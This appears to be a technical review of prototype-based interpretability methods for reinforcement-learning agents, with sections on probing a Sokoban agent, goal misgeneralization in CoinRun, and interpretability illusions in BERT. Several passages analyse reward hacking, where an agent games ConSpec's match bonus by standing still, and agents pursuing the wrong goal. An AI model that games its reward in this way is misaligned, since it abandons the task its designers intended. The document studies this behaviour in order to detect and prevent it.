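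A model can have high fidelity without explaining the agent's choices, because an agent often repeats its last action for many steps. If it does so 95 per cent of the time, a model that always predicts the previous action has a fidelity of 95 per cent. Ragodos and colleagues therefore also tested *flip points*, the states in which the agent switches to a different action, because such a model would be wrong at every one of them.

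| Game | ProtoX, all states | ResNet, all states | ProtoX, flip points | ResNet, flip points | Prototypes after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 95% | 95% | 84% | 80% | 33 |
| Seaquest | 96% | 98% | 87% | 99% | 42 |
| Mario 1-1 | 93% | 99% | 94% | 97% | 17 |
| Mario 8-3 | 95% | 99% | 89% | 99% | 12 |

ProtoX clearly does more than repeat actions. On average, using prototypes lowers fidelity by three percentage points. The drop is larger than it sounds in Mario 1-1, where ProtoX disagrees with the agent in 7 per cent of states, compared with 1 per cent for the ResNet.

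People probably most want an explanation at flip points, because there the agent takes different actions in two almost identical frames. In Seaquest, ProtoX predicts the wrong action at 13 per cent of flip points, so about one in eight of its explanations there would be for an action the agent did not take. A user who can see the agent's real action can discard these cases. In the remaining cases, ProtoX and the agent chose the same action, but perhaps for different reasons.

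Two other comparisons look much more favourable to ProtoX but are less informative. VIPER, which imitates an agent with a decision tree, had a fidelity of 45 per cent in Pong and 31 per cent in Seaquest. It can't work with images, so Ragodos and colleagues gave it numerical features extracted from the games, and those features may partly explain its poor result. GAIfO, another imitation method, did even worse, which Ragodos and colleagues say is typical of methods of its type on image-based games.

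All these figures come from a single training run per model, so it isn't clear how much they would vary between runs. Nobody reported whether a second run would produce the same 17 prototypes. This is a more serious gap for anyone who reads the prototypes, because two runs could have equal fidelity and still divide the game into quite different situations.

### The Mario agent that never jumps

To test whether ProtoX can help diagnose a bad agent, Ragodos and colleagues trained a Mario 1-1 agent that never jumps. It always dies when it runs into the first Goomba, a small walking enemy. They then trained ProtoX on a recording of this agent.

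For the state in which Mario runs into the Goomba, the most similar prototype came from the beginning of the level, where there are no obstacles and Mario can safely run. To find out why ProtoX rated these states as similar, Ragodos and colleagues covered the prototype's picture one patch at a time and measured how much its similarity to the Goomba state changed. The resulting importance map highlighted only the sky. They concluded that the agent behaves badly because it looks only at the blue sky.

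They repeated the test with a ProtoX model trained on a good agent. Its most similar prototype for the same state showed Mario jumping to hit a brick and kill a Goomba, and the map highlighted the area around Mario.

Both maps describe ProtoX, which has its own encoder and had no access to the agent's network. Suppose the bad agent presses the same buttons whatever is on the screen. Its network might ignore the picture, respond only to the sky, or detect the Goomba and run into it anyway. All three networks would produce the same recording, so ProtoX would learn the same prototypes and give the same map for each. The map therefore can't show which network the agent has.

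Another, simpler explanation for the sky is that it fills a large part of many frames, and the encoder is trained to keep what it needs to reconstruct them. The good agent's recording includes jumps, so ProtoX has to distinguish states with something to jump over from states without. It can imitate the bad agent without learning this distinction because that agent's recording has no jumps.

A researcher could test the conclusion by covering the sky in the frames that the agent itself receives and, in a separate test, covering the Goomba. The agent never jumps, so its chosen action may stay the same in both tests, and it would be better to measure the probabilities the agent gives to each action. If covering the sky changed these probabilities and covering the Goomba did not, the conclusion would have some support.

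### Firing at nothing

In Seaquest, the player controls a submarine that shoots enemies, rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. To show what a prototype stands for, Ragodos and colleagues overlaid the 60 states most similar to it, each nearly transparent. In the overlay for one prototype of the firing action, the submarine appeared in several places near the bottom of the screen, and the common feature was enemies to its right.

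Some other firing prototypes show the submarine shooting at empty water. The agent had learned when enemies were about to appear and fired before they entered the screen. Someone who knows the game well can work this out, but others might conclude that the agent wastes its shots. Ragodos and colleagues acknowledge that ProtoX doesn't show that the agent is anticipating anything. Showing the next second of the episode beside each prototype would probably help, because the enemy would then be visible.

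Their reading of another prototype, for moving up, is open to doubt. They describe it as the submarine going up for oxygen with divers on board and no enemies in the way. But in the overlay of similar states, the submarine's position stayed about the same while the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers varied. If the agent were going up because its oxygen was low, the similar states would probably have low oxygen too. The prototype may just represent a position from which the agent often moves up.

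### Putting prototypes inside the agent

*Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023) introduces the Prototype-Wrapper Network, or PW-Net. It keeps the encoder of a trained agent and replaces only the last layer, which turns the encoding into an action. The replacement compares the encoding with prototypes that people have chosen.

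Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco (2023), in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, give the equations. PW-Net has a separate trainable projection $h_{i,j}$ for each prototype $j$ of each action $i$. With $z$ for the encoding of the current state, the strength of action $i$ is

$$a'_i = \sum_j W'_{i,j}\;\text{sim}\big(h_{i,j}(z),\,p_{i,j}\big)$$

PW-Net uses ProtoPNet's similarity function. People choose the prototypes $p_{i,j}$ and set the weights $W'_{i,j}$. Training adjusts only the projections, so that PW-Net's actions come close to the original agent's.

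In Car Racing, where the agent sees a track from above and controls steering, acceleration and braking, Kenny and colleagues defined prototypes for turning right, turning left, accelerating and braking. The description of their code, reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms, gives the example of a state that closely matches the prototypes for turning left and accelerating, so the car does both. Suppose the right-turn prototype has a steering weight of 1 and the left-turn prototype has a weight of −1. If a state has a similarity of 0.2 to the right-turn prototype and 0.9 to the left-turn one, the steering value is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7, so the car turns left.

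In Car Racing, PW-Net controls the car itself, so its prototype matches determine what the car does. ProtoPNet's main advantage is likewise that its matches determine its output, and ProtoX loses this because it is a separate model that imitates the agent. PW-Net earned as much reward as the original agent in this task, and Kenny and colleagues reported that it helped people judge when to trust the agent.

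PW-Net's explanations apply only to PW-Net, though, which doesn't always act like the agent it was built from. In Pong, the two chose the same action in 88.9 per cent of states. An engineer who deploys PW-Net in place of the original agent can accept the difference. Someone who wants to understand the original agent faces the same problem as with ProtoX, but to a lesser degree because PW-Net uses that agent's encoder.

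*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems* (Xiong, Tang and colleagues, 2023) applies the approach outside games, to a solar power plant that stores energy in batteries and as hydrogen. The agent decides when to store electricity and when to sell it. Plant operators presumably already think in terms of typical situations, so human-designed prototypes fit well there.

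### Learning the prototypes instead

Choosing prototypes by hand takes time and knowledge of the task, so Borzillo and colleagues built Shared-PW-Net, which learns them. It has a small pool of prototypes, and each action has two or three slots. During training, each slot gradually settles on one prototype from the pool. An action's slots should settle on different prototypes, but different actions may share one. Shared-PW-Net also uses projection, so each final prototype is a real state.

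Their main comparison included PW-Net\*, a version of PW-Net with trainable prototypes and weights but no pool or slots. They tested each model on 30 episodes for each of 15 random seeds.

| Model | Car Racing reward | Car Racing error | Pong reward | Pong fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 218.41 | | 11.94 | |
| PW-Net | 218.57 | 0.06 | 10.72 | 88.9% |
| PW-Net\* | 112.05 | 343.80 | 8.85 | 84.8% |
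| Shared-PW-Net | 219.35 | 0.44 | 13.03 | 88.1% |

In Car Racing, making the prototypes trainable in the simplest way halved the reward, while Shared-PW-Net matched the original agent's reward. However, Shared-PW-Net's error, the mean squared difference from the original agent's actions, is about seven times that of PW-Net, so it drives somewhat differently from the original agent.

Borzillo and colleagues attribute the improvement to the slots and to a new way of choosing the starting prototypes. This method groups the states in which the agent takes each action and uses the centres of the groups. In Car Racing, the new starting prototypes raised the reward from 211.48 to 219.20 with a pool of four prototypes, and from 214.30 to 219.09 with a pool of eight. With six, they made almost no difference, and in Pong they sometimes lowered the reward slightly. Even the lowest of these Car Racing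 rewards is far above the 112.05 of PW-Net\*, so the pool and slots probably matter more than the starting prototypes.

They also interpret the six prototypes of a model with three slots per action. For steering, two prototypes represent turning right and one represents turning left. For accelerating, three prototypes show a straight or gently curving road, and for braking, three show the approach to a curve. But the left-turn prototype is also one of the three for accelerating, and both right-turn prototypes are among the three for braking. The same picture therefore stands for a left turn in one explanation and a fairly straight road in another. The two right-turn prototypes may also be near-duplicates. These problems don't affect the driving, but they make the interpretations less convincing.

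### Principal prototype analysis

*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, from March 2026, finds prototypes separately from training PW-Net. The method runs the trained agent and collects its encoded states, grouped by action. It then trains a small network with two losses. One pulls states with the same action towards a shared vector and pushes other states away from it. The other is meant to preserve the shape of the data, on the assumption that encoded states lie on a curved surface that is nearly flat in any small region. After training, the method finds the real state nearest to each action's shared vector and gives it to PW-Net as the only prototype for that action, which stays fixed.

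The paper compares the rewards in six environments. The figures are averages over five rounds of training.

| Environment | Original agent | PW-Net | Principal prototype analysis | PW-Net\* | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 219.56 | 220.72 | 220.91 | −10.23 | −1.56 |
| Pong | 12.07 | 10.72 | 14.96 | 8.64 | −19.47 |
| Bipedal Walker | 312.32 | 308.27 | 312.10 | 197.85 | −105.68 |
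| Lunar Lander | 214.75 | 216.38 | 218.01 | 131.01 | −423.41 |
| Humanoid Standup | 74,930.50 | 74,980.37 | 75,112.60 | | |
| Acrobot | −85.54 | −84.67 | −83.12 | | |

The automatic prototypes perform at least as well as PW-Net's in every environment, though most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The lead is clearest in Pong, but PW-Net's figure there comes from the original publication, not a new training run, so differences in set-up could explain part of the gap.

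PW-Net\* earned 112.05 in Car Racing in the tests by Borzillo and colleagues but −10.23 here, and the two results are hard to reconcile. Apparently the performance of PW-Net with trainable prototypes depends heavily on the details of the training. The low scores show that it's easy to train prototypes badly, but they don't establish how much reward an agent generally loses by using learned prototypes.

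People chose the prototypes only for Car Racing and Pong. In the other four environments, the state is a list of physical quantities rather than a picture, and PW-Net uses stand-ins such as the average encoding for each action. With these stand-ins, it still does about as well as the original agent. The trainable projections can make several quite different sets of prototypes work, so a high reward is weak evidence that a prototype represents a situation that the agent itself distinguishes.

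The very low scores for k-means seem to contradict this, but the k-means model probably differs from PW-Net in some other way. It uses the centres of groups of states with the same action, and such a centre should be fairly similar to the average encoding for that action. A more useful comparison would give PW-Net one randomly chosen state per action. If the reward stayed the same, the choice of pictures would matter only to people viewing them.

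### Readable categories and learned ones

People can choose prototypes that are easy to recognise, but the choice also imposes their categories on the agent. Suppose an agent brakes before sharp curves and when the car starts to skid, but the only braking prototype shows a curve. PW-Net then has to treat both situations as similar to that curve. If its projections can do this, PW-Net will brake at the right times but give the wrong explanation for braking during a skid.

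An explanation with one prototype per action is also not very informative. "The car brakes because this state resembles a typical braking state" adds little to the fact that it brakes. Principal prototype analysis has this limitation too, although it learns its prototypes. ProtoX can do better because it can give several reasons for the same action, such as a pipe, a hole or a brick.

Automatic methods still rely partly on human categories, because someone has to define the actions. In the Humanoid Standup task, the agent sets 17 continuous controls at once. Principal prototype analysis reduces them to one label, the control with the largest absolute value. Hard pushes on a joint in opposite directions therefore count as the same action and share one prototype.

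Learned prototypes can also be harder to read than human-chosen ones. In the 2026 paper's survey of Car Racing prototypes, people rated how well each picture represented its action on a scale from 1 to 5. The automatic and human-chosen pictures scored about equally for accelerating, and the human-chosen ones scored slightly higher for the other actions. These small differences suggest that automatic selection makes prototypes only slightly harder to read when the task is easy to picture. The survey doesn't show whether people could read the prototypes for Humanoid Standup.

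Researchers have much more experience with learned prototypes in image recognition, where difficulties persist. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 papers published between 2019 and 2025 and found that the main problem was the quality and number of the prototypes. A small set is easier to read, but a larger one lets the model learn more meaningful prototypes, and nobody knows how to find the best number. Even a clear picture of a prototype doesn't show whether the model matched its shape, colour or texture.

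Some of the methods in their review combine learning with human judgement. In one, people inspect the learned prototypes and remove those that depend on irrelevant details, such as the background. In another, people rate prototypes, and a model trained on the ratings helps to select and retrain them. Elhadri and colleagues point out that both methods need prototypes that each stand for one thing, because people find it hard to judge a prototype that mixes several. Such methods could also work for agents. A researcher could let ProtoX learn its 17 prototypes, remove or split the unclear ones, and measure how much the changes reduce fidelity.

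### Agents that use prototypes from the start

ProtoX and PW-Net both start with a trained agent. *This State Looks Like That* (2026) describes ProtoSAC, which instead builds prototypes into the agent as it learns from rewards. ProtoSAC is based on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for tasks with continuous actions. Each prototype represents a group of states and has its own probability distribution over actions, a bell curve with a learned centre and width. The agent mixes these distributions, giving more weight to the prototypes most similar to the current state.

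For example, suppose a state's weights are 0.7 for a prototype whose average steering value is −0.8 and 0.3 for one whose average is 0.2. The average steering value for the state is then 0.7 × (−0.8) + 0.3 × 0.2 = −0.5. As with ProtoX's evidence, a researcher can see how much each prototype contributed, but here the agent itself does the calculation.

On eight continuous-control tasks, including balancing a pendulum and landing a spacecraft, ProtoSAC performed as well as ordinary SAC. This suggests that an agent can use prototypes from the start without losing reward. ProtoSAC doesn't imitate a separate original agent, so there is no fidelity to measure. Someone still has to work out what each prototype stands for, and can't do so from the reward.

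## From matching states to what the agent has learned

Suppose a researcher trains an agent on OrangeTree with ConSpec and finds a prototype whose best-matching states show that the agent has picked up a box or a table. The researcher concludes that the agent has learned to pick up flat objects. The conclusion rests on five separate claims:

1. The best-matching states share a property, such as showing that the agent has taken a flat object.
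2. The prototype responds to that property and not to something that usually accompanies it.
3. The agent's own network represents the property.
4. The property changes what the agent does.
5. The agent would pursue the property even where it no longer brings reward.

Each of the five claims can be false even if all the earlier ones are true. Which claims need to hold depends on the use. Finding the moment when the agent took the box requires only the first two, while predicting the agent's behaviour in a new environment requires the fourth and often the fifth.

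### The property and its companions

Step 1 requires a count, but ConSpec's published evidence is only pictures. Still, flat objects appear in all the published OrangeTree matches, so step 1 is probably sound for that prototype.

Step 2 is harder. After the agent takes a box in the first room of OrangeTree, the ball it could have taken instead is still on the floor. A prototype that matched "a ball is left and there is no box" would separate successes from failures just as well as one that matched "the agent has the box". Removing the ball would show which of these the prototype matches, but changing the colours of the walls and floor wouldn't.

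ConSpec's training rules out features that accompany a key event but are also common in failures. In the four-key task, for example, a prototype is unlikely to match only the agent's position outside the key room, because the agent also leaves that room in failed episodes.

A prototype may also match a state only when two conditions hold together. In a grid of 25 cells, a researcher could draw all four combinations of key gone or present and agent inside or outside, then compute the match score for each. If the score were 0.9 with the key gone and the agent outside, but 0.2 whenever either condition was missing, the prototype would stand for the combination. Sun and colleagues don't report scores for such edited pictures, so ConSpec supports step 1 and only part of step 2.

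### Whether the agent's network represents the property

In the key tasks, ConSpec computes its match scores with a separate encoder, so even a perfect result on the first two steps is evidence only about ConSpec's network. It's less clear whether the agent shared an encoder with ConSpec in OrangeTree. Either way, the test in the recoloured room shows that a good match doesn't guarantee a competent policy, because the prototypes worked there straight away and the policy didn't.

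The agent's behaviour can support step 3 without any prototype. An agent that reliably takes the flat object, whatever its type or colour, must have something in its network that distinguishes the flat objects it has encountered from the round ones. This argument is strong in OrangeTree, where the agent has to choose between objects.

Matching states are much weaker evidence of what the agent has learned in the four-key task. An agent that takes every key it sees and then moves on never needs to know which keys it already has. "The first key is gone" could therefore be an accurate name for a prototype even if the agent's network kept no record of that fact. The agent could keep such a record in its recurrent memory, which has 512 units. To test whether it does, a researcher could train a simple classifier to predict from this memory, during the waiting period, whether the agent took the key.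 The test would have to include episodes in which the agent did not take the key, and the pictures would have to look the same in both cases.

ProtoX leaves step 3 open too, because Ragodos and colleagues trained it without access to the agent's network. PW-Net gets further because Kenny and colleagues built it around the trained agent's encoder, so anything it detects must be present in that encoder's output. But the original agent may ignore some of that information. It computes its action as $Wz + b$, where $z$ is the encoding. Suppose one number in $z$ indicates a curve and another a skid, and their weights for braking are 1 and 0 respectively. The agent then brakes for curves and ignores skids, but one of PW-Net's trainable projections could still pick up the second number. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* likewise describes PW-Net as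 using the original policy as an additional input signal, without completely copying it.

For PW-Net, step 4 only requires arithmetic. In the earlier Car Racing example, the car would turn right instead of left if its similarity to the left-turn prototype fell from 0.9 to 0. Step 2 remains uncertain because a picture of a left turn also contains grass, a stretch of track and a car at a certain speed, and the calculation doesn't show which of these produced the similarity of 0.9.

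### What was reinforced and what was learned

ConSpec has an advantage over ProtoX because its prototypes help train the agent. The agent earned a bonus whenever its match score peaked above 0.6. One could therefore argue that the separate encoder hardly matters, because the prototypes show what training reinforced, and an agent that got better at collecting the bonus has presumably learned to bring about the states that earn it.

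This is a good argument, and it shows that ConSpec's prototypes are more informative about the agent than an outside observer's would be. But an agent can learn something other than what the bonus was meant to reward. Suppose the flat object always lay to the left of the round one. A bonus for taking the flat object would also reinforce going left and taking whatever is there. Both policies would earn the same bonus in every training episode, so the bonus could not determine which one the agent learned.

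The agent can also learn behavior that the prototypes didn't reinforce. Three prototypes were often enough for the four-key task, so if each stood for a different key, the agent must have learned to take the remaining key because of the final reward. Because the prototypes change during training, the agent earned its early bonuses for matching earlier versions of them, while a researcher usually looks at the final ones.

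ConSpec trains each prototype on at most 32 stored episodes but gives a bonus for a high score in any state the agent reaches, so the agent might find unrelated states that score above 0.6. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes *reward hacking* as doing well on a substitute reward and badly on the true one. The agent would be doing this if it collected match bonuses and stopped trying to open the door.

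The agent can earn more reward from repeated matches than from the final door. With the seven-step reward formula, it might not even have to move, because tied scores count. If it could stand still in front of an unchanging view with a score of 0.7, every step would tie with its neighbours and earn a reward of 1.4 (with $\lambda = 0.2$ and $R = 10$), for a total of 11.2 over eight steps.

ConSpec has a partial defence. An episode spent standing still would fail and enter the failure store, and training would then lower its best match. This correction stops once ConSpec freezes a prototype's stores, because no new failures enter them. A 3D room offers many more new states to exploit than a small grid world does. The potential-based formula removes the incentive altogether.

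Sun and colleagues report no behaviour of this kind, and it can't have been common in OrangeTree, because their agents came close to the maximum task reward there. A researcher could check for it by displaying all the states that earned a bonus late in training, including those from failed episodes. These states would also be a better record of what was reinforced than the best matches from successful episodes.

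### Probes and interventions in a Sokoban agent

Steps 3 and 4 call for work inside the agent's network. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) give a detailed example in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, which studies an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the agent moves around an 8 × 8 grid and must push four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull a box back, so one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The agent learned from 250 million steps of play and has no built-in model of what its moves will do. The researchers wanted to know whether it makes plans anyway.

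The agent's network has three recurrent layers. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them three times before each move. Bush and colleagues guessed that these numbers might record two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer can also be "never". These facts concern the future, so a researcher can determine them only after the episode ends.

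Bush and colleagues then trained *probes*, linear classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. Each of their main probes took only the 32 numbers for one square as input and had 160 adjustable weights. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. As a control, they trained similar probes on the raw board to check whether a probe could predict the property without the agent's activations.

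The correct answer for most squares is "never", so a probe could reach high accuracy by always predicting it. Bush and colleagues therefore calculated an F1 score for each of the five possible answers and averaged them. In the best layer, the average was 0.86 for the agent's own path and 0.93 for the boxes. The control probes scored 0.23 and 0.25. When the probes also received the eight neighbouring squares as input, the control scores rose to 0.46 and 0.52, still far below those of the agent's layers. The agent's network therefore holds the information in an easily readable form, as step 3 requires.

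Researchers can also use the method to reject a hypothesis. Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent stores a list of its next ten actions (left, left, up and so on). The probes for these actions took a whole layer as input and had 64 times as many weights, but they did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The researchers concluded that the agent doesn't plan by listing its future moves.

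For step 4, Bush and colleagues changed the agent's activations while it played. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. A probe has one vector of weights for each possible answer. They added the vector for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They used one set of 200 levels with routes for the agent and another 200 with routes for a box. Each set came from 25 designs, which they rotated and reflected.

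The table compares these results with the probe scores. "Random" refers to interventions with random vectors of similar length.

| Layer | Agent's path: probe F1 | Took the long route | Random | Box's path: probe F1 | Took the long route | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 0.87 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 0.86 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 0.93 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 0.87 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

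The trained vectors worked far more often than the random ones, and the plans that the probes decoded from the network changed along with the agent's route. The random vectors still succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short route can divert the agent. Their success rates also varied widely between sets, with standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points for the agent's path. A success rate of 56 per cent is therefore less impressive than it would look without this control.

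A network can represent a property clearly at a point where changing that representation has little effect. The probe for the boxes' directions was most accurate in layer 2, but interventions on the boxes worked best in layer 3. Bush and colleagues found a sharper case in another 200 levels, where the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent still needs. The agent solved none of these levels by default, but it solved most of them if it had to stand still for a few steps first, which gave it more time to compute. Some of the interventions had the same effect as this extra time. But in layer 2, adding the vector for pushing the box out of the way worked no better than adding a random vector.

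An intervention can fail even if the agent uses the property. When Bush and colleagues made the added vectors too large, the success rate fell, probably because the activations no longer resembled any that the network normally produces. Most of their results come from a single agent, though they found similar signs of planning in agents of other sizes and in one with a different type of network.

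A researcher could do the same for OrangeTree by training a probe on the agent's own activations to predict whether it is carrying a flat object, and comparing it with a probe trained on the raw picture. They would then add the first probe's "flat object" vector to the agent's activations while it was carrying a ball, and see whether the agent tried to climb on the ball in the last room. If ConSpec has a separate encoder, its prototype can't replace the probe's vector, because the prototype's coordinates have no meaning in the agent's network. The prototype would still help the researcher choose which property to probe for.

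### The agent that ran past the coin

An agent can represent a property and act on it without pursuing it for its own sake. Testing step 5 requires separating the property from the reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) did this with the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

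Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which the agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Their formal definition requires the agent's behaviour to look goal-directed and its reward to be low. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out that they define goal-directedness formally but not low reward, so someone still has to decide how many coins the agent must miss for its reward to count as low.

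Langosco and colleagues also ran a test close to the key-and-door tasks. In a maze with keys and chests, opening a chest used up one key, and only the chests gave a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was valuable. When they reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was holding.

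Another experiment shows that two parts of one agent can learn different things from the same reward. PPO trains a policy together with a *critic*, which estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to states at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then let the agent walk through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right and passed through. The policy had apparently learned "move right", while the critic had learned something closer to "be at the wall". A ConSpec prototype is also separate from the policy it helps to train, so there is little reason to assume that it will match what the policy has learned any better than the critic did.

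The CoinRun agent arguably did nothing wrong. In training, going to the end of the level always earned the full reward, and nothing indicated that the coin was the point. For the same reason, past rewards can't show whether the agent learned to reach the coin or the end of the level. To find out, someone has to put the agent in a situation where the two goals conflict.

### How much variety prevents the mistake

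The mistake is often easy to prevent. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels made the mistake much less common. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure, but also reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20 per cent of each level could find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent learned to go for the coin after further training on levels where the coin had been moved, without any information about rewards on those levels.

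A little variety in the training levels isn't always enough, as Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly on the right one. If the reward in each level lies between 0 and 1 and 1 per cent of the training levels are distinguishing, an agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible result may well settle on such an agent.

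In the experiments, a mouse searched a maze for cheese that was usually in the top left corner. With standard training, the agent kept going to the corner until about 10 per cent of the levels distinguished reaching the cheese from reaching the corner. The threshold was similar in a version of the keys-and-chests task, but only about 1 per cent in a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested methods that train more often on levels with high *regret*, the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so these methods select those levels more often. In the first maze, all of the methods worked even when only 1 per cent of the levels were distinguishing levels. But in the task with keys and chests, one of them did worse than standard training because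 it estimated regret badly.

### Coin or end of the level

Suppose someone had trained the original CoinRun agent with ConSpec and inspected a prototype. The table gives invented match scores for two prototypes, one that responds to the coin and one to the end wall.

| Picture | In the training levels? | Coin prototype | Wall prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin beside the end wall | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
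| Neither coin nor end wall | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Coin in the middle of the level | No | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| End wall without a coin | No | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In the training levels, the two prototypes have the same scores, loss and best-matching pictures, all of which show a coin beside a wall. A researcher who expects the agent to seek coins would probably name either prototype "reaches the coin". Looking at 8,000 pictures instead of eight wouldn't help, because no picture in the training levels distinguishes the two prototypes.

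Scoring the last two kinds of picture would show which prototype it is, but not what the agent pursues. Even with a perfect coin prototype, the agent would have earned every bonus at the end of the level, so it could still have learned to run right. To find out, the researcher has to move the coin and watch the agent, which doesn't require a prototype. The prototype's pictures can help in planning this test, because each feature they share, such as the coin, the wall or the position at the far right, is a possible goal to separate from the others.

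With ConSpec, the researcher must also account for the bonus when interpreting the result. Suppose an agent trained on the one-key task enters a version where the door is already open and makes a five-step detour to fetch the useless key. With a discount factor of 0.99, arriving five steps late at a reward of 10 reduces the return by at most about 0.49. In training, a match score of 0.9 at the key added a bonus of 1.8. The detour would therefore have been the right choice under the rewards the agent received, and it wouldn't show that the agent had misunderstood them. An agent trained with the potential-based formula gains nothing overall from a match, so the same detour would be much better evidence that it had come to pursue keys for their own sake.

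## How matching states can suggest a meaning that is not there

All five claims in the previous section depend on a person looking at a few best-matching states and naming what they share. The clearest evidence that this can go wrong comes from a study of BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) treated each number as the activation of one neuron and collected the ten sentences that activated it most. A prototype's best-matching states are found in almost the same way.

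### One neuron, three meanings

Bolukbasi and colleagues searched different sets of text for the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the same network. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In sentences from novels, people took things out, such as a document from a briefcase or a business card from a pocket. Someone who had seen only the Quora sentences would probably have named the neuron "meanings of songs" without much doubt.

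To find out how common this is, they used four collections with 624,712 sentences in total and made sets of ten sentences in three ways. Some sets held the top ten sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, some the top ten for a random direction (a vector of random numbers), and some ten sentences drawn at random. Two people judged whether each set had a pattern, which had to cover at least three of the ten sentences. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not how the set had been made.

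| Set of ten sentences | Number of sets | Both people found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The top sentences are more alike than random ones. But a random direction gives a pattern as often as a neuron does, so finding a pattern is no evidence that the neuron stands for it. Each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four collections.

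Some directions in BERT do keep a meaning across different collections of sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences in each of four collections into five bands by a neuron's activation, then checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent from band to band. By chance, a word would show such a trend 1.7 per cent of the time in one collection and almost never in all four. The trend appeared in all four for 1.9 per cent of the pairs of a neuron and a word. The ten sentences that activate a direction most strongly don't show whether it is one of these.

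### Why almost any direction looks tidy

BERT places similar sentences close together, so its latent space contains many clusters. The sentences furthest along any direction tend to come from one or two clusters at the edge, so they look alike. These clusters are real, but the direction only happens to point at them. Another collection of sentences fills a different part of the space and has other clusters at its edge, so the same direction appears to mean something else.

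Unusual sentences make this worse. In the Quora collection, the 1 per cent of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48 per cent of the top-ten places. One question about a line in a Dr. Dre song was in the top ten for 56 neurons. The effect persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues left out the most distant 10 per cent. It also doesn't seem to depend on their measure of similarity, because adjusting for vector length, as cosine similarity does, gave mostly the same top sentences.

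The people judging the sentences contributed too. One of them recorded about 0.6 patterns per set and another recorded 1.6.

States from the same room look alike, so they probably lie close together in an agent's latent space. Every episode passes through the same rooms, so even a random vector may match similar states across episodes. The moments around a key pickup are also rare compared with the long waits. If the states from those moments lie far from the others, they could be the best matches for many vectors, including some that have nothing to do with keys.

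The problem also occurs in image recognition. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled 123 neurons of a network that recognises scenes in photographs. They labelled each neuron twice, using a different collection of labelled pictures each time. The two labels were very different for 60 of the neurons. One neuron was labelled "pool table" using one collection and "horse" using the other.

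They recommend using pictures similar to those the network was trained on, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several collections. Both make sense for prototypes, because states from the training levels show what a prototype matches in practice, and states from other levels show whether its name still fits.

### Eight meaningless prototypes

The following calculation is only an illustration. Suppose ConSpec has learned eight prototypes, none of which means anything, and that the best matches of each are no more alike than ten random sentences. Each display then has a 14 per cent chance of seeming to contain a pattern. The chance that at least one of the eight does is

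$$1 - 0.86^8 \approx 0.70$$

If the displays instead behave like those for random directions, 8 × 0.82 ≈ 6.6 of the eight would seem to have a meaning.

The 14 per cent figure counts only the random sets in which two people agreed that there was a pattern. A single person found a pattern in about 33 per cent of the sets (14 per cent plus half of 38 per cent). At that rate, the chance of at least one false pattern among eight prototypes rises to 0.96. A researcher who looks through eight prototypes alone and reports the one that makes sense runs roughly this risk.

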